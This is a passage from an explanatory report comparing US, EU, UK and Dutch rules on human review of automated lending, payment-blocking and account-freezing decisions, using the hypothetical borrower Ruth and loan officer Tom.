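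Rules the state adopted on 19 November 2026 partly define the phrase by listing relevant factors: the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A firm that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Under those factors, a lender would struggle to justify refusing a review for a $300,000 mortgage. It could more easily justify refusing one for a $200 advance, because an officer's time might cost more than the loan would earn. Borrowers of small sums may therefore have the weakest claim to a human review, although some of them will need the money most.

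The rules also extend the act to loan servicing and debt collection. If software denies a struggling borrower a repayment plan, she may be able to ask for a person to reconsider.

It isn't fully clear what lenders must do when they offer worse terms than the customer wanted. If Ruth asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $3,000, federal law doesn't require the lender to send her a refusal notice. But Colorado's act defines an adverse outcome to include a decision that materially reduces access to a service, which seems to describe her offer. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor listed accepted counteroffers and loans priced above the lender's best rate among the points that the state's rules would ideally settle.

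### Who will enforce Colorado's act?

Ruth couldn't sue a lender under the act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. In most cases the attorney general must first give the firm 60 days to correct the violation, though that requirement expires in 2030. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time post. A lender deciding whether to hire reviewers might reasonably conclude that an investigation is unlikely.

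Enforcement is also barred for now. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April the court approved an agreed order that stops the attorney general from enforcing either the old law or its replacement. xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the act, which gives it until about 17 December.

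Lawyers describe the order's effect in two ways. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note from 27 November, says that the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. On that reading, enforcement is only delayed, and a lender that ignored Ruth's request in January could still face enforcement in the summer. Legal 500 reports that the order covers violations *occurring* up to that fourteenth day, in which case the attorney general could never pursue the January violation under the act. The order doesn't strike down the act on either reading, so lenders still have to comply from 1 January. xAI may also decide not to file its motion.

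The attorney general must also give a formal opinion on the rules, and the state must then publish them. They become final 20 days after publication, so they will miss the act's start date unless the state publishes them by about 12 December.

The table sets the American rules beside the European and British ones.

| Jurisdiction | Duty to explain a refusal | Duty to offer human review | Duty to review before deciding | Legal force |
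|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to them | No general duty | No | Binding on lenders |
| US model-risk guidance | None | None | No; people test the model, not each decision | Not enforceable in itself |
| California | Information about the software's processing and output, on request | An appeal to a person, unless the lender offers an opt-out | No, but a meaningful review takes the decision outside the rules | Binding from 1 January 2027 on firms and data within scope |
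| Colorado | Plain-language account within 30 days | Yes, where commercially reasonable | No | Binding from 1 January 2027; a court order limits enforcement |
| European Union | Explanation on request under the Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, on request | Only if no exception to Article 22 applies | GDPR binding now; the directive applies through national law |
| United Kingdom | Information about the automated decision | Yes, on request, after a solely automated decision | No, except for some decisions based on sensitive data | Binding since 5 February 2026 |

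## When must a person look at a blocked payment or a frozen account?

A bank in the EU or the UK can usually let its software stop a suspicious payment before anyone has looked at it. The law largely accepts this because Ruth's payment to the builder is supposed to arrive within seconds, whereas a lender can hold her loan application until an officer has read it. Stricter rules apply to some of the bank's possible next steps. From July 2027, an EU bank that uses software to decide whether to close her account will need a person to take a meaningful part in that decision. In the UK, customers can often already ask for a person to review the freeze if software froze their account.

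### The decisions that need a person

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* explains that it supplements the GDPR and doesn't create a separate data protection regime. Paragraph 5 of the regulation's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (European Union, 2024) allows banks and other covered firms to adopt decisions that result from automated processes, including profiling and AI, on certain conditions.

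The software may use only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. The customer must be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion to the authorities. For a list of decisions, the regulation also requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". The table applies that list to Ruth.

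| What the software decides | Is it on the list? |
|---|---|
| To open her account, or refuse to | Yes |
| To close her account | Yes |
| To carry out or refuse a one-off transfer, if she had no account | Yes |
| To put her through stricter or lighter checks | Yes |
| To freeze her account until she sends a document | Unclear |
| To block her payment to the builder | No |

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person takes a meaningful part in a decision, whereas Article 76(5) requires the bank to involve such a person.

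Accuracy and appropriateness are separate questions for the reviewer. Suppose a program matches Ruth to a member of parliament and moves her to stricter checks. The regulation treats members of parliament, their parents and their children as high-risk, a rule that Privacy First (2026), a Dutch privacy foundation, considers unfounded. The reviewer can check whether Ruth is the politician or merely shares her name. But if she is the politician's daughter, the reviewer has little room to decide that stricter checks are inappropriate, because the regulation already classes her as high-risk.

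The wording is ambiguous about existing customers. It covers any decision "to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship". If "refuse" also applies to "maintain", the bank must involve a person only when it ends an existing relationship. Otherwise, it might also have to involve one whenever it decides to keep a customer, such as after a routine review that found nothing wrong. The narrower reading is far more workable, although the article treats approvals and refusals alike everywhere else.

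### Can software still open an account by itself?

Ruth's passport, face and name all passed their checks, and her account opened within minutes without anyone looking at her application. Article 76(5) covers decisions to enter into a relationship as well as decisions to refuse one, so on its plain wording an EU bank could no longer open an account without a person looking at the application.

A rule for approvals makes sense in a law against money laundering. Impostors who get accounts don't complain, so human intervention is the only one of the article's safeguards that could catch them.

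Having a person review every new account would also be expensive. A bank that opens 2,000 accounts a day would need about 18 full-time reviewers to spend four minutes on each. At 20 seconds each, it would need fewer than two, but it would have difficulty showing that the reviews were meaningful.

The wording seems to require human intervention in every listed decision. A bank might argue that a decision is "subject to" human intervention as long as a person *can* step in, much as a court's ruling is subject to appeal. It would then need reviewers only for applications that the software refers and customers who object. But the customer's right to challenge a decision appears separately, so a requirement for human intervention that depended on a challenge would add very little. The intervention must also ensure the accuracy of "any" listed decision, which checking a sample would not do.

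The looser reading is closer to current practice. Nonnemann, a compliance consultant, writes that for large financial institutions "manual review of every customer or transaction is no longer realistic". This is plainly true of transactions, but most transactions aren't on the list. Account openings are much rarer, and a bank can review them if it pays reviewers and makes applicants wait, so the strict reading would be expensive for banks but not absurd.

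The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has not settled the matter in its work on due diligence. AMLA finished its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) on 30 September, and the draft goes next to the European Commission for adoption. Its summary covers what information firms must collect, which sources they may use to verify identity and what features electronic identification must have, but doesn't mention human intervention. An online bank planning for July 2027 must therefore either hire reviewers it may not need or rely on a generous interpretation of the law's wording.

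### Blocked payments and temporary freezes

The only transactions on the list are occasional ones, meaning those for a customer who has no continuing relationship with the firm, such as a man who walks into a money-transfer shop and sends cash to his brother. Ruth has an account, so her payment to the builder is part of an existing relationship and falls outside the list.

Article 76(5) therefore requires a person to take part in the decision if an alert leads the bank's software to increase due diligence on Ruth, even if the bank then only asks her for a payslip. It doesn't require a person to take part when the same software blocks a €2,000 payment to her builder, although Ruth would mind that more.

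A frozen account is harder to classify. In June 2026 AMLA (2026) opened a consultation on draft guidelines for monitoring existing customers. The law firm summary *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (CMS, 2026) explains that a firm that can't get updated information could temporarily suspend or restrict transactions before ending the relationship. It would have to keep the risk of money laundering under control in the meantime.

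During a two-day freeze, Ruth is still a customer and will soon have her money, so the bank hasn't refused to maintain the relationship. A six-month freeze is hard to distinguish from closing the account. AMLA's draft doesn't define when a freeze becomes a refusal. In its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), the Electronic Money Association, which represents payment firms, objects that the draft leaves the length of a "temporary" suspension undefined, which could lead to prolonged restrictions on customers. It wants time limits that vary with the missing information and the risk. A limit would also stop a bank from freezing an account indefinitely to avoid the human intervention that closing it would require.

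The draft does rule out a program that freezes every account on the day the customer's passport expires. If Ruth's passport expired, her firm would consider her risk level, the country that issued the passport and whether a new copy would tell it anything useful. It would not have to collect a new one automatically.

Article 76(5) may not govern every fraud block. The regulation allows firms to use data they process under it only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and it forbids commercial use. A bank that stops Ruth's payment because the "builder" looks like a swindler is protecting Ruth, which is a related but different purpose. If the bank uses one model for both purposes, it will have to check which data it may use for each. The phone Ruth pays from may be valuable evidence of fraud, but the bank would need to show that it obtained this information through due diligence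 before using it in a decision under Article 76(5). AMLA's draft would help the bank show this, since it apparently lists internet addresses and device locations among the reasons to review a customer. Privacy First wants both removed from the list because people bank from cafés and workplaces, and hide their location for good reasons.

### Other EU law on fraud decisions

Where Article 76(5) doesn't require a person, Article 22 of the GDPR may still restrict the software if its decision affects the customer seriously enough. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* lists fraud detection among the uses that may fall under Article 22. It also reports that a data protection authority fined a company whose software deactivated accounts over suspected fraud. The authority's decision can still be appealed.

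A bank has a better case for automating payment blocks than an online lender has for automating credit decisions. Both might rely on the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the lender has to explain why an officer couldn't have read the application the next morning. A bank can't wait that long to check an instant payment, because the money would already be gone.

But this argument justifies going without human review only for the first few minutes or hours. Once the software has stopped the payment, a reviewer has time to examine it, so the bank can no longer say that only software could have decided. If a payment blocked on Monday is still blocked on Thursday, the bank needs another reason for not having reviewed it.

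Article 76(5) itself might count as an EU law that authorises automated decisions, which is another of Article 22's exceptions. But the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA judgment that a national law of this kind must give the customer human intervention as well as a chance to contest the result. Article 76(5) lets customers get an explanation and contest the result for every automated decision it covers, but requires human intervention only for those on its list. If the Court applied the same standard to EU legislation, a bank that relied on Article 76(5) to block payments would be wise to offer human review even where the article doesn't require it.

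The AI Act adds no human review requirement for most fraud systems. It lists high-risk uses, regardless of how badly a particular error could hurt someone, and the relevant entry covers software that evaluates creditworthiness. A program that looks for stolen cards or laundered money doesn't do that, so it would fall outside the entry even without the exception for detecting financial fraud. That exception matters most for software that comes close to evaluating creditworthiness, such as a program that looks for forged payslips in loan applications.

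The exception probably exists because banks are expected to look for financial crime, and extra duties could slow down work that protects customers. That is a weak reason to leave out human oversight, since losing access to a bank account can hurt a person at least as much as being refused a loan. Colorado's act also leaves out fraud prevention.

The exception depends on what the software is for. If a lender uses its fraud score only to identify forged documents, the exception applies. If the lender also uses the score to judge whether an honest applicant will repay, it is assessing creditworthiness, and the software should still count as high-risk even if it is called a fraud tool.

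### Frozen accounts in the UK

In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO gives the example of software that freezes someone's bank account because of possible fraud, and says this "can be a significant decision". The freeze affects the person's finances and may cause other harm. Freezing someone's only account the day before their rent is due is clearly significant, but freezing a spare account containing £12 probably isn't.

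A bank often can't tell these cases apart in advance, because it may not know that Ruth has no other account. The ICO says a firm should apply the safeguards to every such decision unless it is confident it can tell who will be seriously affected. In practice, a bank that freezes accounts automatically should tell every affected customer about the decision and let them ask for a person to review it.

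For a decision not to count as solely automated, the guidance requires a person to take part before the firm applies it to the customer, while the result can still change. Suppose software freezes Ruth's account at 11 p.m. and a reviewer confirms the freeze at 9 a.m. For those ten hours she was subject to a solely automated decision, however careful the later review was. The bank can lawfully work this way, but it owes her the safeguards. The reviewer's decision to keep the account frozen is arguably a new one, made with a person's involvement, so the bank should record what the reviewer did, as the ICO expects.

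Whether a person must look at a blocked payment depends largely on how the software chose it. If managers decided to hold every first payment above £1,000 to a new payee, the software might only be applying their rule to Ruth, and the ICO wouldn't count that as a decision. A fraud score that combines her phone, her past payments and the time of day is an evaluation of her, so it is a decision. A bank that replaced a good model with a blunt rule could therefore hold up more honest customers while having fewer duties to them.

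The UK bars firms from relying on "recognised legitimate interests" for these decisions, so a bank will need another lawful basis for an automatic freeze, even if preventing crime is one of those interests. If it relies on ordinary legitimate interests, it will have to weigh the harm to people like Ruth.

### How speed decides whether anyone can review a payment

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read an alert about Ruth's payment, phone her and decide. A payment that may take until tomorrow can wait for this. An instant payment can't, so the software must send or stop it, and any review has to come afterwards.

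The Electronic Money Association says most payment firms monitor transactions after the money has moved, so that investigations do not delay legitimate payments. It adds that some risks become visible only across several payments. A launderer who splits €50,000 into 40 transfers may look ordinary until the tenth or twentieth.

The order makes a large difference to Ruth. If the software wrongly blocks her payment, she can explain what it is for and send it again. If it wrongly lets her €2,000 go to a fraudster, a review an hour later may help the bank close the fraudster's account, but the money may already have been moved. This favours stopping a payment when the fraud score is very high. At lower scores, nearly all flagged payments are honest, so the bank would delay many of them to stop one fraud.

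The association and AMLA appear to disagree about how far a firm can use lack of time as a reason to check a payment only afterwards. AMLA's draft links the choice between checking before and after a payment to the firm's "ability to assess or intervene". The association fears that any technical capacity to stop a transaction would then oblige a firm to check it first. It wants AMLA to confirm that firms may check afterwards when the speed and volume of payments justify it, taking into account how many honest customers an earlier check would delay. It also opposes any suggestion that firms should redesign legitimate products just to allow earlier checks, if later controls are effective.

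The association accepts that gaps in monitoring shouldn't come from poor product design, which weakens its argument. A firm that lets a new customer send €20,000 instantly on her first day is itself responsible for the lack of time to review the payment. A lower limit for new customers would leave most payments as fast as before and give a reviewer time to look at the riskiest.

Some firms can't stop a transfer once it is under way. The association describes services that start a transfer but leave a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, to settle it. These firms can still check the customer and the receiving address beforehand. The association wants AMLA to accept later monitoring as the main control in such cases, if the firm documents the constraint and shows that its monitoring as a whole still works.

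### What happens to an alert

If Ruth's payment triggers an alert, the software may close it without showing it to anyone. CMS reports that AMLA's draft would permit this only where the automated analysis found nothing suspicious or unusual and no other significant sign of money laundering or terrorist financing. The condition is sensible but partly circular, because it relies on software to identify the cases in which software can be trusted. If the analysis misses something, no analyst will see the alert, so the bank can find the mistake only by checking a sample of closed alerts.

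The remaining alerts go to analysts who investigate suspected financial crime. The draft would require firms to assess alerts without undue delay, deal with the riskiest first and escalate those that need more work. An analyst looking at Ruth's payment would compare it with what the bank knows about her and perhaps ask her for the builder's quotation. A large first payment to a stranger is unusual for her, but a quotation for a new roof would explain it. If the analyst can't find an innocent explanation and comes to suspect money laundering, the bank must report the suspicion to the national financial intelligence unit.

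The difference between unusual and suspicious is therefore central to the analyst's work. Privacy First complains that AMLA's draft blurs this difference by referring to the reporting of unusual transactions, which the regulation does not require. It points out that many unusual things have nothing to do with crime. If analysts reported everything unusual, they would just be passing the software's alerts on to the authorities.

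News reports need similar care. Under the draft, bad publicity about a customer is a reason to review her file. A search program might find a report that a woman with Ruth's name has been charged with fraud. Where firms process data about criminal offences, Article 76 requires procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. The analyst has to check whether that woman is Ruth and, if she is, must not treat the charge as a conviction.

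A small shortage of staff soon creates a long queue. Suppose a bank has 12 analysts who each clear 25 alerts a day, or 300 in total, and its software sends them 360 a day. After 50 working days, 3,000 alerts are waiting, which is ten days' work. The bank can shorten the queue by hiring more analysts, letting the software close more alerts, raising the score that triggers an alert, or giving analysts less time for each one. The last three options don't require anyone to check whether the bank is missing more crime.

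A bank that deals with the riskiest alerts first ranks them by the danger of money laundering and ignores the harm that waiting does to the customer. If the bank freezes Ruth's account over a minor discrepancy, her alert may be near the bottom of the queue, and riskier ones will keep arriving ahead of it. A bank could avoid this by ranking frozen accounts separately, by how long the customer has been without money.

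### Can analysts judge what the software tells them?

An analyst needs to know what caused an alert to disagree with it sensibly. Many firms buy their monitoring software, and the supplier may keep its methods secret. According to the Electronic Money Association, AMLA's draft requires these firms to have enough information to oversee, challenge and explain the software, but not to understand its full technical workings. The association asks AMLA to define "sufficient information". It argues that a firm should understand the software's role, main assumptions, outputs and limits, but shouldn't need access to its code or training data.

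That is a reasonable standard for an analyst, who would gain little from reading code. But she needs to know that the software flagged Ruth because the builder's account is three days old. If she sees only "risk: 87", she can't tell whether a quotation for a roof addresses the concern.

In its reply to AMLA, Privacy First says that the section on automated monitoring never mentions that human intervention has to be meaningful. It argues that people often blindly believe what a computer produces, especially when the result matches their prejudices, and that a person can't judge from such outputs whether someone is a criminal. It wants a ban on automated profiling to detect crime.

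The first complaint is well founded, but it matters less when a bank closes an account, because Article 76(5) already requires meaningful intervention there, whatever AMLA's guidelines leave out. The article doesn't list closing an alert or blocking a payment, so the guidelines were the obvious place to set a standard for those decisions.

The claim that people can't judge the outputs is too strong. An analyst has to find out whether the payment has an ordinary explanation, not whether Ruth is a criminal. The analyst can phone Ruth to ask, which the software usually can't do. The claim is stronger when the analyst never contacts the customer and has only the score and a list of transactions. A ban would also leave large banks searching millions of payments by hand or with very simple rules, and Privacy First doesn't show that these methods would treat customers more fairly.

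According to Privacy First, a March 2026 report by the Dutch national audit office, *Significant consequences, unknown benefits*, found no evidence that banks' work against money laundering is effective. This doesn't mean that analysts do their job badly. A bank that reports a suspicion often can't know whether it was right, so the analyst gets little of the feedback that would help her improve. The costs are also uncertain. When AMLA asked firms to estimate what its monitoring guidelines would cost them, the Electronic Money Association declined to comment.

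### Why the bank may not explain itself

Suppose an analyst wrongly reports Ruth to the authorities, and the bank then decides to close her account. Anti-money-laundering law generally forbids firms to tell customers about such reports, an offence often called tipping off. A launderer who learned of the report could move the money or destroy records before investigators arrived. The rule can't make an exception for innocent customers, because the bank doesn't know which customers are innocent when it files a report.

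Article 76(5) reflects this by removing the right to an explanation and a challenge in relation to a report. As worded, the exception doesn't cover the account closure. Ruth could still ask why she is losing her account, but the reason might be that the bank suspects her of laundering money, and telling her so would come close to revealing the report. The bank will probably give her a vague answer. If it has made a mistake, such as attributing another customer's payments to her, she won't know about it and can't correct it.

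The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned in August 2026 that a person who is refused a current account can't participate fully in society. Privacy First, which quotes this advice, asks AMLA to set conditions for suspending or restricting an account. The bank would have to ask only for relevant information, explain why it needs it, allow enough time for a reply and phone the customer if the reply is unsatisfactory. The employee handling the case would need to know that type of customer and their sector.

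A bank could do most of this without revealing a report, because it can ask Ruth about a payment before it suspects anything. A conversation is much less useful once the bank has reported her. Privacy First proposes that at that stage an independent body, such as an ombudsman, could see the confidential file and intervene. That body could notice that the bank had confused Ruth with another customer, without telling her what the bank suspected.

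## What makes a review more than a formality?

Suppose a loan officer reviews 60 applications an hour that a credit model has already scored. The screen shows a score and a recommendation for each one, and the officer clicks "agree" or "change". If the officer takes a meaningful part in these decisions, they fall outside the EU and UK rules on solely automated decisions. Otherwise, the lender is in the same legal position as if no one had reviewed the applications.

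Those laws don't say how carefully Tom has to read a file, so regulators have tried to fill the gap.

### The UK's five criteria

In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO lists what it expects of a reviewer. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can really affect the result;
- be able to influence that result;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
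- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A reviewer can have influence or authority without having both. A trainee whose notes a manager reads has influence but can't change a decision herself. An officer whose contract lets him reverse any refusal has authority, but it is of little use if his screen has no button for reversing one.

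The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, so it rejects spot checks. It also wants them to do this before the lender applies the decision to the customer. Entering data doesn't count as taking part, so an employee who copies Ruth's payslip into the system has not reviewed her application.

The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the ICO already required active rather than token involvement, but now puts more weight on the reviewer's capacity. That could be difficult for a lender that buys its credit model from a supplier and knows little about how it works. The ICO warns that profiling is often complex, which makes its results hard for reviewers to explain or challenge.

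In the draft's example of a review that passes, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who is often late, and a human resources manager looks at the data before deciding to issue a warning. The example doesn't specify how long the manager took or whether anyone asked the worker to explain.

In its draft impact assessment, the ICO considered describing the stages of automation and specifying which ones include meaningful human involvement. It rejected that option, which also included a wide review of technical and organisational measures, as too difficult to deliver. Lenders therefore have to judge for themselves which stages qualify.

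Employers seem to have misjudged whether their human review was meaningful. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no person took a meaningful part. The sample is small and none of this concerned lending, but a recruiter with a ranked list of candidates works much as Tom does.

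### Still a draft

The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. It had planned to publish the final guidance in spring 2026, but by July the timetable in the ICO's *Technology* had changed to winter. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming, as did the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* later that month. So there is no final text to compare with the draft. The previous version remains available until the final one is published, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

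Judging by its advertising report, the ICO doesn't seem to have softened its position since March. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* says that the ICO expects meaningful oversight to involve more than looking at results afterwards. The ICO also repeats that a decision can still be solely automated when a person had some involvement.

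Since 12 May 2026 the ICO has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code probably won't take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, whereas the guidance isn't binding.

### What the Dutch guide adds

The Dutch data protection authority published a guide to meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes the guide's four parts, which cover people, technology, process and governance. The guide covers decisions on credit applications, among others, according to *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a page on the Dutch government's Digital Government site.

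The March consultation version of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) contains dozens of questions for firms to ask themselves. The authority stresses that the document isn't a checklist, but it covers what hinders reviewers in much more detail than the ICO does.

The Dutch authority also expects more of the reviewer than the ICO does. Both give the example of a worker whom software flags for clocking in late, but in the Dutch version the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. The ICO's fifth criterion covers the data and factors behind the decision, so the human resources manager could meet it by checking the clocking-in records. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to consider facts the software never had, and sometimes to contact the person. For Ruth, whose credit file contains another woman's missed payments, that could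 mean a phone call to ask where she has lived.

But questions can be intrusive, and the authority reminds firms to collect no more data than they need. It also warns that reviewers have their own biases and may distrust software that is more accurate than they are.

What appears on the screen can also affect the reviewer's judgment. A red risk score can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a score of 0.5 means little without an explanation of what produced it. The authority suggests having reviewers decide some cases without the software, or adding randomly chosen cases to those it flags, so that reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious.

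Formal authority to override a system also has little effect if staff are discouraged from using it. When Polish job centres introduced software that profiled unemployed people, the system recorded every change, according to the staff handbook. A trainer warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the software. A bank could easily cause the same problem by requiring officers to justify their decisions only when they override the system.

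The table compares both regulators' criteria with California's shorter, three-part test.

| | UK draft | Dutch guide | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | General understanding of the software; a team can share the expertise | Part of the test |
| Facts to consider | Data and factors behind the decision | Also relevant facts the software lacked | Analysis is part of the test |
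| Power to change the result | Ability, discretion and authority | The same, without fear of punishment for using it | Authority is part of the test |
| Timing | Before the decision applies to the customer | Before the final decision | Not one of the three parts |
| Time per case | No figure | Enough for the decision, but no figure | Not one of the three parts |
| Evidence | A record of what the reviewer did | Override rates, complaints and tests with planted errors | Not one of the three parts |
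| Status | Draft guidance | Published guidance | Binding regulation |

The Dutch authority has applied its rule on timing to software that selects people as possible risks. In a letter of 8 August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) required that a selection have no significant consequences for the person until a human has been meaningfully involved. According to the Dutch government's summary of the authority's advice, selection that meets this condition needs no special legislation. By the same reasoning, a bank's software can put Ruth on a list for an analyst to examine, but freezing her account at the same moment would not meet that condition.

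### The Uber fine

The Dutch authority also fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case about automatic suspensions. This was the second-largest penalty under the GDPR, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*.

Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the software could close the account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. After 171 French drivers complained, the case went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, but Gore-Langton gives the period as 2020 to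 2022.

The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22's prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, and that it no longer closes accounts permanently through software alone. This doesn't answer the finding, which concerns Uber's earlier practices. The European Data Protection Board says that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final judgment.

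The temporary suspensions are relevant to banks in the EU. A driver who can't work for a week loses a week's income, even if Uber later restores the account. Likewise, if a customer misses a rent payment because their account is frozen, releasing the account later doesn't undo that. If the decision survives the appeal, a bank would be unwise to assume that a freeze has no significant effect just because it is temporary.

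Other parts of the case apply less well to financial decisions. Uber could have left a driver's account open while somebody looked at the route on a map, but a bank checking an instant payment can't wait like that. The finding also doesn't apply directly to British banks, because the UK has replaced Article 22's general prohibition with safeguards.

The case doesn't help much with Tom either. The authority found that Uber's decisions were fully automated, so its finding doesn't settle how much a reviewer has to do when there is one.

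### What can a firm offer as evidence?

Even a careful review is hard to defend if nobody recorded it, because it can be difficult for outsiders to tell it from a review that was not meaningful. The Dutch data protection authority raised this issue when it examined how the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, selected people for checks. One of its concerns was that human involvement after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to show that it was.

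A useful record would show what the reviewer saw, what else they looked up and why they agreed or disagreed with the software. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to justify accepting a result as well as rejecting it. If 400 of Tom's files contain the same sentence, "score consistent with application", those files are evidence against the lender.

Time per case is easy to measure, and a very short time can show that a review was inadequate, since nobody can read a 12-page credit report in eight seconds. A long time proves less, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of 50 files and a little over four minutes on each of another ten averages about a minute per file. Those ten applicants may have had a proper review, but the ICO's criteria apply to the other 50 as well.

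A lender can also show what its reviewers are able to find out. An officer who can open the original credit report, see the addresses attached to each debt and phone the applicant could discover Ruth's problem, but an officer who sees only the score and the recommendation has almost no chance of doing so, however long he looks at them.

The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer changes the software's result. The Dutch authority recommends tracking it, but only as a starting point for further investigation. A low rate may mean that the software is nearly always right or that the reviewer is hardly reading the files.

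A reviewer who changes 20 of 1,000 recommendations has an override rate of 2%. Here, a recommendation is wrong if it depends on a factual mistake, such as attributing somebody else's debts to the applicant. These invented figures show three ways to reach that rate.

| Model and reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Reviewer corrects | Reviewer spoils | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
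| Poor model, passive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Poor model, reviewer changes one file in 50 at random | 200 | 4 | 16 | 212 |

If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Knowing the override rate alone isn't enough to work out all three values. The random reviewer in the bottom row leaves more wrong results than the software would have produced alone.

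A higher rate of overrides isn't necessarily better, and setting a target would be a mistake, because an officer who has to change 5% of results can always find some to change.

The Dutch authority suggests a better test, planting errors to see whether reviewers find them. If a lender slips in 50 fictitious files with known mistakes, the careful reviewer in the table should catch nearly all of them, the passive one about five and the random one about one. The test covers only the kinds of mistake the lender thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. The authority also points out that staff who feel watched may become less willing to question the software, so the lender has to explain what the test is for.

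If a lender's model is excellent, even a careful reviewer could refuse almost every applicant with a low score, because there would be so few errors to correct. The same pattern counted against SCHUFA, so the lender would need planted tests and good records to show that its officers were thinking for themselves.

### Sixty files an hour

Tom has one minute for each file. He might spend 10 seconds opening it and reading the score, 20 on the application form and 30 on a summary of the credit report, which leaves no time to phone anyone.

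The reviewer can meet some of the ICO's criteria at that speed. He reviews each case early enough if the lender waits for his click before writing to the applicant. He may also be well trained, and the "change" button may work.

His authority is more doubtful. Suppose Tom has to review 60 files an hour, and each override requires a written explanation that takes six minutes. If he overrides three decisions in an hour, the explanations take 18 minutes, which leaves 42 minutes for the other 57 files, or about 44 seconds each. Every override reduces the time he has to review the other files properly, so he has a strong reason not to disagree even though the lender allows him to.

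Whether the reviewer considers the relevant facts depends partly on how his screen is designed. He could spot the mismatch in five seconds if it shows Ruth's addresses beside those linked to the missed payments, but he almost certainly won't if he has to search for them in the full report. Even with the better screen, a minute is very little time to weigh income, spending, debts and repayment history, let alone anything missing from the software's data.

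Some files need less than a minute, such as an application from someone with a large income, no debts and a perfect record. But the lender would struggle to show that all 60 were that simple, especially the refusals. Unless it has strong evidence from planted tests and records, it should assume that most of Tom's decisions are solely automated.

In the UK, the lender could accept this, tell applicants that software makes the decision, and have Tom review the refusals that applicants object to. At ten minutes each, he could review 48 in an eight-hour day. An EU lender that did the same would also need one of Article 22's exceptions, so it has more reason to have Tom spend longer on each case.

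## What can a refused customer obtain from a human review?

Suppose Ruth objects to her refusal and the file goes back to Tom, who now has ten minutes for it instead of one. If software alone made the decision, EU and UK law entitle her to an explanation of how it did so, a chance to reply and a reconsideration by someone who can reverse the result, but not to the loan itself. Her chances of getting the loan depend mostly on whether Tom has information the software lacked, and Ruth can supply it only if she knows what went wrong.

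### From refusal to new decision

In the EU, the GDPR requires the lender to tell Ruth, when it collects her data, that software will make the decision, roughly how it works and what the consequences may be. Lenders typically put this in a privacy notice, which she doesn't read. The same information would be far more useful in the refusal letter, because by then she has a reason to read it.

Ruth can then ask for an explanation, and the lender should give it before asking for her side of the story. This order follows from the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment on credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The judges reasoned that the rights to reply and to contest a decision can't fully protect people who don't yet understand the reasons for it.

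Next, the customer sends her reply. The ICO treats making representations, obtaining human intervention and contesting a decision separately, so in the UK a web form that only stores her comments wouldn't be enough.

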